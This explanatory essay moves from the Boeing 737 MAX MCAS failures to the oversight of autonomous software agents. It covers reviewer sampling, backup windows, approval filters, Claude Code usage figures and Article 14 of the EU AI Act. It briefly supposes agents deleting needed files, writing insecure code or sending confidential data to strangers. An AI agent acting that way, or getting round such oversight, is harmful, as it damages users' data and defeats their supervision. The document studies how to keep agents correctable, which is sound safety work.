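Airline pilots train for failures and work in pairs, and they usually have more time than drivers do. But two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a fault that Boeing had expected pilots to correct. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, false readings from this sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down when it should not have.

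In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within about four seconds, taking one to recognise it and three to react. It classed the failure in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification allowed the system to meet a lower standard, as a favourable controllability rating does for a car.

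MCAS could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at a time, at about 0.27° per second. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have had to counter about 1.1° of movement, and one who took ten seconds, the full 2.5°. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them, so reacting once did not end the fault. On the first fatal flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, but then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A test that measured only the time to the first correct response would have counted many of the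 captain's actions as successes.

The false sensor readings also set off other warnings. One pilot's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crew had to work out which warnings were true while also flying the aircraft. Boeing's simulator tests had included the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots had not faced these warnings.

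The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. The day before, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric stabiliser control. The crew of the second fatal flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, also responded correctly by switching it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the electric control on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

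In 2019 the NTSB, which assisted with both investigations, addressed the assumptions about pilots in seven recommendations. It asked US regulators to make Boeing reassess failures for which the company had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account every warning a crew might see. It also recommended better methods for testing such assumptions, with the help of human-factors experts, and cockpit tools that show pilots which failure to deal with first. Boeing's redesign of MCAS reduced the need for a fast response. The system now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up with the control column.

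### The paradox of autonomy and supervisability

A software agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. Its supervisor is the person who assigned the task or a colleague who reviews the results.

In their 2025 review, Liu and Xu describe a "paradox of autonomy and supervisability", a phrase they credit to Lawless and Sofge. Highly autonomous systems often act faster than people can react, so nobody can monitor them in real time. They also often rely on models whose reasoning people cannot follow, so a supervisor may notice that something is wrong without knowing how to correct it. Liu and Xu suggest reducing the speed or scope of the system's decisions to match what people can supervise, but note that this loses some of the benefit of autonomy.

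This differs from the problem Koopman and Osyk describe, in which a supervisor becomes less vigilant because faults are rare. A slow, easily understood system could still be so reliable that nobody checks it. A fast system could be easy to supervise if its actions took effect only after a delay. Autonomy and supervisability therefore often conflict, but they need not.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses the term "system supervisability" for a similar property. A system is supervisable in this sense if the supervisor can follow the situation, predict the system's behaviour and intervene in time, without having too much to supervise. Agents are harder to predict because their behaviour can change over time and they have a wide range of possible outputs. Users may never see an agent do quite the same task twice, so they may not learn where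 it tends to fail, as a driver may eventually learn that a car struggles at exit ramps.

### Delaying and undoing actions

A software agent can prepare an email and wait for approval, or work on a copy of a database, whereas a driver cannot pause a swerve. If an agent deletes a file, its user may be able to restore it from a backup until the backup expires, which could be weeks later.

Keeping backups longer helps only if someone notices the fault. Suppose users notice half of the remaining undetected faults each week. They can then undo 9% of the faults if backups last one day, 95% if they last 30 days, and 99.7% if they last 60 days. As with the drivers, extra time helps a lot at first and very little later. But restoring a backup cannot retrieve a confidential file that the agent has sent to a stranger.

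Some harm also stays invisible. A driver who misses a red light usually finds out within seconds, and a near miss makes drivers more careful. But a user whose agent has written insecure code may see a program that works perfectly, and so become more confident because of a task that actually failed.

Agents can also work faster than people can read. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that automated workflows in software security can make changes before anyone has a reliable picture of what is happening. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one properly, so the reviewer can check only 30 an hour. If a proper check catches 90% of faults and the reviewer picks actions at random, the review catches 22.5% of all faults. If a filter instead selects the 30 riskiest actions, which contain 80% of the faults, the review catches 72%.

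*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which agents may take some actions freely but need approval for those that require human judgement. This helps only if the filter recognises risky actions. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may treat a harmful deletion as routine tidying, so requiring approval for every deletion is safer than relying on the agent's own assessment. Even a good filter may not be enough when several agents work together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible because the agents' interactions can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret.

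### How often users step in

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong.

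This looks better than the record of drivers who gradually stop checking, but it does not show that experienced users catch more faults. They may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, or interrupt it just to add an instruction. A count of interruptions, like a count of a test driver's interventions, includes needless ones and omits faults that nobody noticed.

Approval rates are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic also reported that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejects exactly the harmful actions would approve 99.9% of requests, and so would one who rejects one action in 1,000 at random. Judging a reviewer requires knowing whether the rejected actions were the harmful ones.

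The same February analysis estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using Anthropic's models through its programming interface were irreversible, which supports reserving human attention for a small share of actions. However, an AI model classified the actions, and 0.8% is still eight irreversible actions in every 1,000.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding assistant would usually fall outside this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to:

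1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
2. stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes Article 14 as requiring measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It also reports concerns that human oversight may be fundamentally incompatible with agents, which are designed to act independently. Article 14 does not require a person to watch every action, which would be incompatible with agents. Herrmann observes that people who use many automated processes have no time to control each one in detail. A company could meet much of Article 14 by delaying risky actions, keeping others reversible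 and giving the supervisor a reliable way to stop the agent.

Article 14 is weaker on proof that supervision works, because it sets no maximum miss rate and does not say how much time a supervisor must have. A stop button may satisfy the last requirement on the list even if the supervisor would almost never press it in time. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with pairs of test drivers, the second person adds little if both make the same mistakes, for instance because both saw the system's answer first.

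Supervisors of software agents are easier to test than supervisors of automated vehicles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the quality of oversight as something to measure from how people interact with an agent. A company could, for example, insert faults into an agent's work on a copy of its files and count how many its reviewers catch. Presenting 299 such faults might take a few weeks and endanger nobody. But reviewers who know the company plants faults will probably check more carefully, so they may catch more than people who expect the agent to be right.
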